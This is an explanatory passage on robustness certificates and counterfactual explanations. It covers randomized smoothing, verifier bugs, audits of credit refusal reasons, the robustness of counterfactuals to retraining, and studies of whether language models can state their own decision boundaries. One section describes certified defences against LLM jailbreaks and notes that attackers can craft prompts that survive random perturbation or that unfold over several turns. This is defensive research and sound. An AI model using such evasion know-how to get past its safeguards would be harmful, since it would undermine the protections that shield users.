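Verifiers have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition at least once returned a wrong result or claimed a counterexample without supplying it. The winner did so once and the fourth-place tool 94 times. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. They discover a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already knew the answer. They therefore include some problems with known answers, and would like tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Two researchers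 had an AI coding assistant write the second-place tool over two months, and the organisers list no wrong results for it.

Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many proofs assume that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round, and two computers can round differently. An input very close to the decision boundary may therefore fall on different sides of it in different software. Ladner and colleagues fix a reference version of the software for this reason, but concede that this can't settle borderline cases for every implementation.

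### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing only needs a network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to build a smoothed classifier from any existing one. To classify an input x, the smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of x, runs the original classifier on the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. It returns the most common answer.

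Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original classifier gives answer A on a share p of all noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed model then answers A for every input within a straight-line distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

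The formula comes from the worst case, in which somebody moves the input by a distance r to make A lose as many noisy copies as possible. Cohen and colleagues prove that, among all classifiers with the same p, A loses the most copies when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. If that boundary is at distance t from x, noise carries a copy across it only when the noise in that direction exceeds t, so p = Φ(t/σ) and t = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). A keeps its majority until the input reaches the boundary, which takes a move of length t. With any other classifier that has the same p, A also keeps its majority for any move shorter than t.

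The loan model has a flat boundary, so the formula should give the exact radius. With σ = 5 thousand on both income and savings, the model refuses about 96.3% of noisy copies of our applicant. Φ⁻¹(0.963) is about 1.79, so the radius is 5 × 1.79, or about 8.9 thousand, which matches the distance to her minimal counterfactual. For a curved boundary, the certificate is usually smaller than the smoothed model's true radius.

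Nobody can observe p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues ran 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower estimate of p, chosen so that a certificate is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The number of copies limits how large R can get, because even if all 100,000 agree, p might be as low as 0.99993, which gives an R of about 3.8σ. More noise would raise that limit, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, their method certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a distance of 0.5.

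Whether such distances are large depends on how the change is distributed across the image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.16 spread evenly changes each of them by about 0.003, less than one step in 255. The same distance also allows a single colour value to change from 0 to 1. A slight rotation, which a person would hardly notice, changes many pixels by a lot and usually falls far outside the certificate.

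The certificate holds only for the smoothed model, not for the original classifier. A bank that certified the smoothed model but deployed the original would have no guarantee about its decisions. The certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, since a model can give the same wrong answer everywhere within the certified distance.

Each certificate, whether from smoothing or a verifier, also applies to only one input (the aircraft properties are an exception). The bank can't compute an applicant's certificate until she applies. It can measure beforehand the share of test inputs that receive a certificate, but this predicts the share among future applicants only if they resemble the test data.

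### Certificates for language models

Normally distributed noise can't be meaningfully added to text, because adding 0.3 to a word doesn't produce another word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as the reason the method used for images doesn't carry over. Most recent proposals randomise the text in other ways. For instance, *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes parts of the input at an adjustable rate, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with a step that removes noise.

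A short calculation shows how large a change such a method can certify. Suppose the smoothed model makes many copies of a letter, deletes each word of each copy with probability q, and takes the majority answer. If an attacker changes r words of the letter, the deletions remove all of them from a given copy with probability qʳ, leaving that copy as it would have been without the attack. The attacker can therefore shift the majority's share by at most 1 − qʳ. If the share was 0.99, the attack cannot change the answer as long as 1 − qʳ is below 0.49.

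| Share of words deleted | Changed words that the certificate allows |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 |

A guarantee that changing six words won't alter the model's answer requires the model to give the same answer 99% of the time with 90% of the words deleted. That might work for deciding whether a long film review is favourable, but it seems hopeless for a loan application decided by one figure. A guarantee against twenty changed words would require deleting nearly 97% of the words.

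Counting changed words also ignores their meaning, as does counting changed characters. A certificate that covers any one-word change guarantees that inserting "not" won't change the answer, even though for many questions it should.

Proofs that measure distance by meaning have their own limits. The small text classifiers in the verification competition work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a sentence. Each proof starts from generated variants of a sentence that have roughly the same meaning. It must show that the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the smallest box containing the variants' embeddings. The proof covers the small classifier, but not the language model that produces the embeddings. It also doesn't show that the embedding of a new paraphrase will fall inside the box.

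The goal is clearer for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse. The model should refuse a harmful request whatever text an attacker adds to it, so here the developer wants the refusal to be insensitive to changes. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method for text added at the end. A safety filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two tokens, and so on up to a chosen limit. If the attacker added no more tokens than the limit, one of the checked prompts is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever it would have caught the request alone.

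This proof needs no assumption about how the attack works, but each extra check could wrongly refuse a harmless prompt. If the attacker can scatter the added words through the text, there are far more versions to check, about 10²² for twenty words hidden among a hundred others. The guarantee also depends on the filter, which may miss the same request when it is worded differently.

SmoothLLM, another defence, relies on a much stronger assumption. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls it the first formal certificate against jailbreaks. The formal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that the attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed. The guarantee then follows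 from a probability calculation. For example, if each random copy is harmless with probability 0.8, at least five out of ten copies are harmless with probability 99.4%.

The weak point is k, which a developer can't measure for an attack that nobody has written yet. An attacker who knows about the defence will look for text that survives random changes, and the certificate then doesn't apply. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* instead assumes that an attack with k changed characters may still work with some small probability, estimated from data. This is more believable, but it makes the result closer to a forecast from known attacks than to a proof about all attacks. The paper also mentions attacks that manipulate the model over several turns of conversation, which a guarantee about one prompt doesn't cover.

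*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing defences as a general class and applies its own version to models that outsiders can only query, which would be useful to a company that rents its model. But it, too, is about resisting jailbreaks. These certificates offer very little help with the ordinary question of where a language model's answer flips, unless the task is small enough to try every input.

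### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

Certified distances are small partly because the proofs are loose. They could also be small because every accurate model has adversarial examples close to its inputs, in which case better proofs would not help much. Two well-known theorems seem to support the second explanation, but both depend on assumptions about the data.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider inputs on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. Take a class whose region, according to the classifier, covers at most half the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class's data anywhere, compared with data spread evenly over the sphere. Then the share of the class's inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have no differently classified input within ε is at most

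V · √(π/8) · e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

The theorem depends on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. More generally, nearly all of the surface lies close to any region that covers half of it, so almost every input is close to the boundary. With n = 3,072 (the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image), ε = 0.1 and evenly spread data, only about one input in seven million could be robust, whatever the training method.

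Whether the theorem rules out a robust classifier then depends on V. Suppose one class fills only the northern cap of the sphere, starting at a distance of 0.1 from the equator, and another class fills the matching southern cap. A classifier that cuts along the equator classifies every input correctly and is robust at every distance below 0.1. This is consistent with the theorem because each cap covers less than one seven-millionth of the sphere, which puts V above seven million and the bound above 1.

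The theorem probably doesn't apply to real photographs for the same reason. Pictures of dogs must make up far less than one in seven million of all possible images, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. People are also evidence against the assumption. A person sorting photographs is a classifier in the theorem's sense, and changes too faint to see don't alter her answers. If V were small enough for the theorem to apply to changes that faint, no classifier could be that stable.

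Shafahi and colleagues also show that high dimension alone does not cause the problem. Replacing each pixel with a block of four identical pixels gives an image four times as many dimensions and doubles all straight-line distances between images, but telling the classes apart is exactly as hard as before. The spread of images within a class seems to matter more than the number of pixels.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the size of the model. They measure robustness by how steeply the output can change per unit of distance. For the loan model this steepness is √5, the number that gave its certificate. Suppose a model with p weights learns from n examples with d features each, and fits their labels more closely than the random errors in those labels should allow. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, its steepness must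 be at least about

√(nd/p)

A network needs about n weights to memorise n labels, but about n × d to do so smoothly, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need roughly 150 million weights. A network with 1.5 million would have to be about ten times steeper than that smooth fit. These figures show only the scale, because the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

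Some of the assumptions look reasonable, since labels do contain errors and large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. Isoperimetry is the doubtful one. It implies that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of the data, and it holds for normally distributed data and for data spread evenly over a sphere. Photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with a smaller effective dimension, which nobody knows how to determine exactly. A developer can also avoid the conclusion by not fitting the noise in the labels.

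Even where the theorem applies, the size it gives is necessary but not sufficient, so ordinary training can produce a very large network that is still steep. The theorem also allows the steep places to be anywhere, including far from any input a user would enter. So neither result shows that the measured ceiling on adversarial robustness is a fundamental limit, or helps a bank work out which applicants are close to the boundary.

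## Audits of counterfactual explanations and credit-refusal reasons

The theorems about explanations prove that some explanations must fail, but not how often a lender's would. One can measure this by running the model on every change a refused applicant could make and comparing the results with her explanation. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) did this in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* for the reason lists that US lenders send to people they refuse. Lenders commonly fill these lists with the features with the largest SHAP or LIME scores.

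### Reasons that lead nowhere

Cheon and colleagues give each feature a responsiveness score, which is the share of possible changes to that feature alone that would win approval. Let R be the set of points an applicant can reach by changing feature j, including any knock-on effects on other features. Then

score of feature j = (points in R that the model approves) / (all points in R)

Their small example is an applicant aged 24 with three loans and no guarantor. She could cut her loans to two, one or none. The model approves her with two or none but refuses her with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always gets her approved, so it scores 1. She can't change her age, so it scores 0. A reason list built from these scores would start with the lack of a guarantor, then give the number of loans, and leave out age.

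The score treats every possible change as equally likely, so it isn't this applicant's own chance of success. The model refuses her if she pays off two loans, and she couldn't tell that from a score of 2/3.

When every feature scores 0, the applicant may still have recourse through a combination of changes. Suppose the applicant in the earlier loan model, with an income of 30 and savings of 20, could raise each figure to 35. Raising only her income would bring her score to 90, and raising only her savings would bring it to 95, but she needs 100. Raising both would bring it to 105. An auditor therefore also has to search combinations of changes to establish that a prediction is fixed.

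An accurate model can unintentionally produce fixed predictions, which applicants can't change. Cheon and colleagues describe 160 past borrowers with two yes/no features: being at least 60 years old and having savings of at least 60 thousand. Among the younger borrowers, most of those with that much in savings repaid, and most of the others didn't. Among the older borrowers, most defaulted in both savings groups. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings, and correctly predicts 120 of the 160 outcomes. A model that also approved older borrowers with enough savings would let older applicants qualify by saving more, but it would predict only 100 outcomes correctly.

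Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets: HELOC, which covers loans secured on homes (5,842 people), a German credit dataset (1,000) and Give Me Some Credit (120,268). They used logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees), and gave each refused applicant a list of up to four reasons. The table shows two of these model types. A list counts as useless if none of its features would win approval when changed alone.

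| Dataset and model | Could win by changing one feature | Only by changing several | Fixed prediction | Useless SHAP lists | Useless LIME lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 82.3% | 93.2% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
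| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 43.3% | 41.8% |

For HELOC with logistic regression, SHAP lists named no helpful feature for 77.3% of refused applicants, but 59% had no single feature that could have won them approval, so even a perfect list could not have helped them in this sense. SHAP lists named a helpful feature for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of the 41.0% who had one, while LIME lists did so for 7.3%. SHAP did much worse on the German data, where nearly three quarters of refused applicants could have won approval through one feature, but no SHAP list named such a feature.

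Only 9 of the 36 features in the German data can change. Dropping the fixed features before choosing the top four raised the share of SHAP lists with a helpful feature from zero to 34.9% on the German data, but only from 22.7% to 29.7% on HELOC. Even a feature that people can generally change may not help a particular applicant.

The type of model also mattered. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 15.6% of the people refused by logistic regression had fixed predictions, compared with 0.2% of those refused by a random forest.

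All of these figures come from simulations. Cheon and colleagues trained the models themselves and assumed what people could change, applying the same rules to everyone, such as "age cannot change". They didn't observe any lender's letters or what applicants did after reading them. Their rules are lenient because they treat some changes as possible that a person could never make in practice, so the share of real applicants with no way to win approval is probably higher. They also converted the data into discrete categories so they could check every reachable point, and different categories could raise or lower the figures.

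A list that is useless in this sense can still be a true account of why the model refused someone, and it can help her notice a wrong entry in her file. Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders might withhold explanations from people with fixed predictions and alert developers or regulators instead. This seems only partly right. These people should learn that no change will help, but they need to check the facts behind the refusal as much as anyone else does.

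### An applicant who should earn less

Even a list of responsive features omits the direction and size of the change needed. Cheon and colleagues examined this using a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset with exact figures instead of categories. For one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, changing income alone would lead the XGBoost model to approve the application only if income fell by at least 581. Another applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she used less than 50.4%, or between 65.1% and 67.7%, so she would be approved at 66% but refused at 55%.

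Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists for this model included any feature that, if changed alone in the direction people would expect, would lead to approval at every value past some threshold. No list consisted only of such features. The lender could avoid this problem by using a model such as logistic regression, in which each feature always affects the prediction in the same direction.

A counterfactual would tell these applicants the direction and size of the change they needed. "With an income of 3,500 you would have got the loan" is accurate, and it would alert a developer to a strange model, but nobody would want it as advice. It is also accurate only for this model and this exact income. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on what happens when such conditions change. A counterfactual may stop holding because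 the lender retrains the model, an equally accurate model gives a different result, the applicant doesn't follow the advice exactly, or her recorded details differ slightly from the true ones.

### After the lender retrains its model

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, trained small neural networks on four datasets and used eight methods to produce counterfactuals for each network. They then made 200 altered versions of each network. Some had slightly shifted weights, while others were retrained from a new random start, on resampled or additional data, or with a different number of neurons. The table shows the average share of counterfactuals that stayed valid, for five of the methods on two of the datasets. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of that feature's typical variation.

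| Method | HELOC, still valid | HELOC, distance | Breast Cancer, still valid | Breast Cancer, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 52.1% | 0.435 | 67.8% | 1.157 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.363 | 58.5% | 0.689 |
| Nearest neighbour | 83.1% | 0.858 | 94.8% | 1.554 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.920 | 97.0% | 1.860 |
| RobX, balanced setting | 100.0% | 0.959 | 99.9% | 1.917 |

Almost half of the ordinary counterfactuals failed on HELOC, although the altered networks mostly agreed with the originals. Retraining on resampled data changed more predictions than any other alteration, but still only 4.9% on average across the datasets. The counterfactuals probably failed because an ordinary search stops as soon as it crosses the boundary. An income of 40 thousand gives the loan applicant a score of exactly 100, so if the bank's new model requires 101, she will be refused even after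 earning the extra 10 thousand. If the boundary is equally likely to move in either direction, about half of such counterfactuals will fail.

RobX was the most dependable remedy. It makes many slightly altered copies of a proposed counterfactual and checks that the model gives them a high probability of approval that varies little between copies. If it doesn't, RobX moves the proposal towards a past case that passes the test. But applicants have to change more, about 2.2 times as much on HELOC as with the ordinary method. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that RobX depends on how well the model's probabilities match reality, and that BetaRCE has to query a set of models for every candidate it considers.

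APΔS tests a candidate counterfactual against random shifts in the network's weights and guarantees with high confidence that it survives shifts of that size. On HELOC, nearly 95% of its counterfactuals survived, and they were closer to the original inputs than ordinary counterfactuals were. But on Breast Cancer, only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the size of the shifts from trial updates of each network, and the shifts were about six times smaller on Breast Cancer, a much smaller dataset. That probably explains much of the difference in survival. The guarantee doesn't cover full retraining, so neither result violates it. A lender would therefore have to test the method against the kind of update it makes.

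Repeated retraining can also move a lender's requirements steadily in one direction. If they rise each year with wages, an applicant who needs two years to reach her target will find that it is higher by then. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that such trends make robust methods fail as well as ordinary ones, and that forecasting from historical data only partly solves the problem. In a method proposed by Ferrario and Loi and described by Jiang and colleagues, the lender adds its counterfactuals to the training data so that later models are more likely to approve applicants who meet them. But these are invented cases, and they can unbalance the data.

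A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year. If it changed its model during that time, it would lend to some people whom the new model would refuse, and it would bear the cost of its own change.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Models that are equally accurate on a task can still treat the same person differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. This matters to an applicant whose lender switches to a different type of model, or who follows one bank's advice when applying to another.

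Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, trained seven types of classifier on HELOC, including neural networks and several kinds of tree-based model. The classifiers' average accuracy was 71%. The study compared five methods designed to be robust. Counterfactuals from the best method, BetaRCE, were valid for 76.5% of the classifiers on average, compared with 44.4% for the worst. BetaRCE had done much better in Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, where every altered model was still a neural network. Tan and colleagues didn't test an ordinary method, so their results don't show how much better the robust methods are than ordinary ones.

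DensityFlow, a method from Tan and colleagues, steers a counterfactual towards combinations of features that are common among people with the desired outcome, where models have plenty of data and tend to agree. It came a close second on HELOC, with 75.7%. On a census dataset it reached 90.1%, against 75.2% for the next best method, while requiring smaller changes than any rival. However, what counts as common depends on who is in the data. Tan and colleagues warn that some groups appear rarely in historical records and that some unusual profiles are legitimate. For example, a self-employed applicant might receive advice that amounts to becoming more like a salaried one.

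A lender that knows which neural networks it might use can guarantee that a counterfactual explanation holds for all of them. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that joins the listed networks into one and searches for a counterfactual that all of them classify as approved. The problem is NP-complete, like similar verification problems, and the guarantee doesn't cover networks outside the list.

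Model multiplicity also casts doubt on the refusal itself. If several equally accurate models would have approved the applicant as she is, she may have more reason to appeal than to change her finances.

### Missing the target slightly

Jiang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a counterfactual that requires a salary increase of £5,342.04, which nobody can arrange exactly. The loan applicant's minimal counterfactual, an income of 38 and savings of 24, has a score of exactly 100. If she aims for it and misses by small random amounts, as likely to be high as low, the bank will refuse her about half the time. This rate is calculated for an artificially simple model rather than observed among real applicants, but it applies to any counterfactual on a nearly straight stretch of boundary.

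The remedy is to aim further inside the approved region. To allow for errors of up to 1 thousand in both income and savings, the applicant needs a target score of 103. The nearest such target is an income of 39.2 with savings of 24.6, which is about 10.3 from where she started instead of 8.9, so the safety margin requires a 15% larger change. For small neural networks, a verifier can check such a margin by looking for a certificate around the counterfactual instead of the original input. Other methods let the applicant choose how much risk of refusal she will accept, then find a target that requires less change at that level of risk.

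*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a way to compute whole regions of valid counterfactuals. A region would be far more useful than a single point to the woman using 99% of her credit. If she were told only to reach 66%, she could cut her use below that and still be refused.

Errors in the original input cause a related problem. Suppose the bank has no record of the loan applicant's savings and fills the gap with the average, 30. This gives her a score of 90, and the bank tells her that an income of 35 would be enough. With her real savings of 20, that income gives her a score of 90, and the bank refuses her again. The bank could avoid this by asking about her savings. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) compares methods on data with missing values. With one value missing, the advice remained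 valid in a median of 71.3% of cases for ordinary methods and 85.6% for robust ones. All the robust methods required larger changes than a method that only minimised the size of the change.

Small differences in the input can also change the advice abruptly, as the theorem on recourse and continuity showed. Jiang and colleagues report a proof that, under some assumptions, giving each applicant a set of varied counterfactuals helps, because similar applicants then receive sets with similar members. However, this makes the explanation longer.

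### What the distance leaves out

Jiang and colleagues note that none of the studies they surveyed tested robustness with users. Those studies mostly measure the effort a change would take by the distance between lists of numbers, which can be a poor measure. For example, saving another 20 thousand was the loan applicant's smallest change by weighted Manhattan distance, but it could take her a decade on an income of 30 thousand.

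Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examined the hidden assumptions behind counterfactuals and lists of principal reasons in a 2020 paper. These include the assumptions that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do and that everyone faces the same limits. For example, a rule that income can rise is true of people in general but not of many pensioners. Cheon and colleagues suggest asking applicants about their own constraints, which would make the advice more realistic but require applicants to tell the lender more about their lives.

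Features also affect each other. Saving part of a pay rise made the loan applicant's target easier to reach, but side effects can work against her. Suppose she earns the extra 10 thousand by moving to an expensive city, and the move costs her 5 thousand of savings. Her score is then 80 + 15 = 95, and the bank refuses her even though she raised her income by the amount in the counterfactual. Karimi and colleagues developed causal recourse, which looks for the easiest action that is likely to win approval after its side effects. It needs a causal model of the applicant's finances, and Cheon and colleagues observe that such assumptions are difficult to check for an individual.

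### Manipulated counterfactuals

Slack and co-authors showed in 2021 that a lender could deliberately make recourse easier for some applicants than for others. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, Slack's team trained neural networks so that people outside a protected group could always get easier recourse than people inside it. The method exploits searches that follow the model's slope, because a tiny change in the starting point can lead these searches to very different counterfactuals.

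One possible defence is to start the search from a random point, but the same applicant could then get different advice on different days. Another is to let the search change fewer features, though it may then miss her easiest option. A third is to use a smaller model, which may be less accurate. An auditor with full access to a small model could instead compute minimal counterfactuals exactly and compare them across groups, since the trick depends on a search that stops too early.

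But a dishonest lender doesn't need a specially trained network. It can send a counterfactual that is harder to achieve and withhold an easier one, and checking that the one it sent is valid won't reveal the easier one.

### Approval without better prospects

Counterfactuals have so far been judged by whether they get the applicant approved, but a loan she can't repay may leave her worse off than the refusal. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, prove that offering recourse can make a lender's decisions less accurate even when following the advice truly improves people's prospects.

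Suppose a bank has a perfect estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying and approves everyone whose chance is at least one half. When it refuses an applicant with a 10% chance, it makes a mistake 10% of the time. Now she follows a minimal counterfactual to the boundary, and her chance of repaying really does rise to 50%. The bank approves her and is wrong half the time. Over the whole population, the error rate rises by

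½ · P(refused and moves to the boundary) − P(refused, moves, and would have repaid anyway)

When refused applicants follow the advice in a counterfactual explanation, the bank's error rate never falls, because the bank had refused only people with less than an even chance of repaying. In Fokkema and colleagues' example with two equally large, bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from about 0.12 to 0.31 if every refused applicant follows the advice. It rises to 0.5 if they change their features without becoming more likely to repay.

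The proof is sound, but it measures harm by the bank's error rate, which seems the wrong measure for the applicant. Her chance of repaying rose from 10% to 50%, and the calculation counts this as a loss because the bank is now less certain whether she will repay. The result also depends on the threshold of one half, and a lender presumably wants much better odds than that. If it approves only people with at least a 95% chance of repaying, an applicant who truly reaches the boundary is a good customer. If her chance was 60% before, the bank would make fewer errors by approving her now than it did by refusing her then. The result is much more worrying for advice that changes only the score.

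Fokkema and colleagues also ran experiments on real data, using a separate model to estimate people's outcomes after they changed their features. On census data, with Wachter and colleagues' method, the error rate of one neural network rose from 16% to 38%, while that of a tree-based model fell from 15% to 5%. Error rates rose more often than they fell on this dataset and on HELOC.

A lender that expects refused applicants to follow its advice can raise its score requirement to compensate. Suppose these applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points. If the bank raises its requirement from 100 to 120, somebody with a score of 100 has to raise it to 120, and somebody with 80 can't reach the requirement. The bank lends to exactly the people it would have approved without offering recourse, but some of them have to make an effort first. The bank gains if that effort makes them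 safer borrowers, but otherwise nobody does.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study what happens when the lender doesn't anticipate the effect but retrains on the results. They imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. In past data, good programmers often have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The degree is a cause of skill, and the activity is an effect of it. If the company advises rejected applicants to increase their activity, the applicants can use a tool that posts something every day. The next model learns that activity no longer indicates skill and rejects the people who followed the advice.

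König and colleagues tested how large this problem can get in several simulated populations, including one fitted to real data on college grades. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse both recommended changing the effect. After the model was retrained on data in which a third came from people who had followed this advice, those people's acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% in the college population. This is close to a worst case, since everyone changed the effect instead of the cause. With a third method, which recommends only actions likely to make the applicant actually qualified, acceptance rates stayed the same in every population.

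That method, improvement-focused causal recourse, is the best available remedy, but it requires the lender or employer to know which features are causes, and the applicant often has to do more. König and colleagues also construct a case where advice to change a cause still fails. In their example, 55% of people who already have a degree are qualified. The model rejects only people with no degree and no GitHub activity, all of them unqualified. Getting a degree would actually make about 18% of them qualified. But the model can't distinguish these new graduates from the earlier ones, and they lower the share of that group who are qualified. Once new graduates make up a fifth of the training data, the updated model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who never needed the advice. The only sure way to prevent this is to build the model without features like GitHub activity, but doing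 so may make it considerably less accurate.

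## Whether language models can say what would change their answers

In the credit audits, separate programs found the counterfactuals by searching for an input on the other side of the model's boundary. A chatbot user is more likely to ask the chatbot itself. Suppose a language model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and his doctor asks what would have led it to predict a low risk. The model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce self-generated counterfactuals, in which a model alters its own input to show what would have changed its answer.

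The doctor can check the figure of 110 by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation. Checking whether a smaller change would also have worked is harder, because she would have to try every smaller change. Mayne and colleagues did this for three tasks with few enough possible inputs to try them all.

### Mapping a whole boundary

In the income task, a model gets a person's age, from 17 to 96, and one of 24 levels of education, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the house-price task, it gets the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and predicts whether the house costs more than $1.5 million. In the heart-disease task, it gets a patient's age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and predicts whether the patient has the disease. Each feature has a short list of allowed values, so there are only 1,920 possible people, 1,600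 possible houses and 1,936 possible patients. A template turns each into a few lines of text.

Mayne and colleagues gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3, every input in each task, so the answers revealed each model's whole decision boundary. The answers don't have to be correct, because a counterfactual describes what the model would answer, not what houses really cost. All the models except o3 ran at a setting that always picks the most probable next token, so they needed only one run per input.

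The researchers then asked the model, in the same conversation, to revise each input so that its answer would be the opposite. In another version, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained how they would measure its size. They checked each revised input against the answer the model had already given to it in a separate conversation. Using a separate conversation matters because a model that can see its answer to the original input may be influenced by it.

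To measure the size of a change, they used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) · Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features. Floor areas run from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so an extra 1,000 square feet is a distance of (1,000/9,500)/4, or about 0.026. The distance between the smallest house and the largest is 1.

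Mayne and colleagues report three results for each model and task. Validity is the share of inputs for which the model's counterfactual flips its answer. Excess distance is how much further a valid counterfactual is from the original input than the minimal counterfactual. If adding 1,000 square feet is the smallest change that flips the answer and the model proposes adding 5,000, the excess distance is about 0.105, which corresponds to the unnecessary 4,000 square feet. Exact match is the share of inputs for which the model finds a minimal counterfactual.

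### Large changes that work and small ones that don't

The table averages the results over the seven models.

| Task | Request | Validity | Mean excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
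| Heart disease | Any change | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

When o3 could make any change, its counterfactuals were always valid, but their mean excess distances were 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In the heart disease task, o3 overshot on average by half the largest possible distance between two patients. o3 could achieve perfect validity without knowing where its decision boundary lies. When it had to make a house expensive, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, which anyone could guess the model would call expensive.

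When the prompt asked for the smallest change, most counterfactuals were too small to change the model's answer. No model found a minimal counterfactual for more than 32% of inputs in any task. The low excess distances in these rows overstate how well the models did, because they cover only valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is valid mainly when the original input was already close to the boundary. However, Mayne and colleagues don't report how far the invalid counterfactuals fell short, so some may have been a single step short of changing the answer.

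Either failure could mislead the doctor. If the model's answer would already have changed at 130, a counterfactual of 110 is valid but makes the boundary look much further away than it is. If she asks for the smallest change and the model gives 130 when its answer wouldn't change until 120, the explanation is false. Running the model once with the suggested value would reveal the second error but not the first, because the answer does change at 110.

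The pattern held under several changes to the experiment. Llama 3.3 70B behaved much the same under 20 rewordings of each request. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, its validity was still only 12% to 13% with three other measures of distance. Sampling the models' words at random also made little difference.

### Why the small changes fail

A counterfactual might fail because the boundary moves when someone rephrases the question. To test this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on them with random sampling. The answers varied only in a narrow band along the boundary, and 91.4% of the counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 versions. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of these failures for this model and task, though the researchers didn't repeat the test on the four-feature tasks.

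Another possibility is that the models can't work out which change is smallest. Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which was closest to the original by Gower's distance. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Chose the closest house | Validity, income | Validity, house prices | Validity, heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 58.1% | 50.0% | 14.8% | 31.6% |
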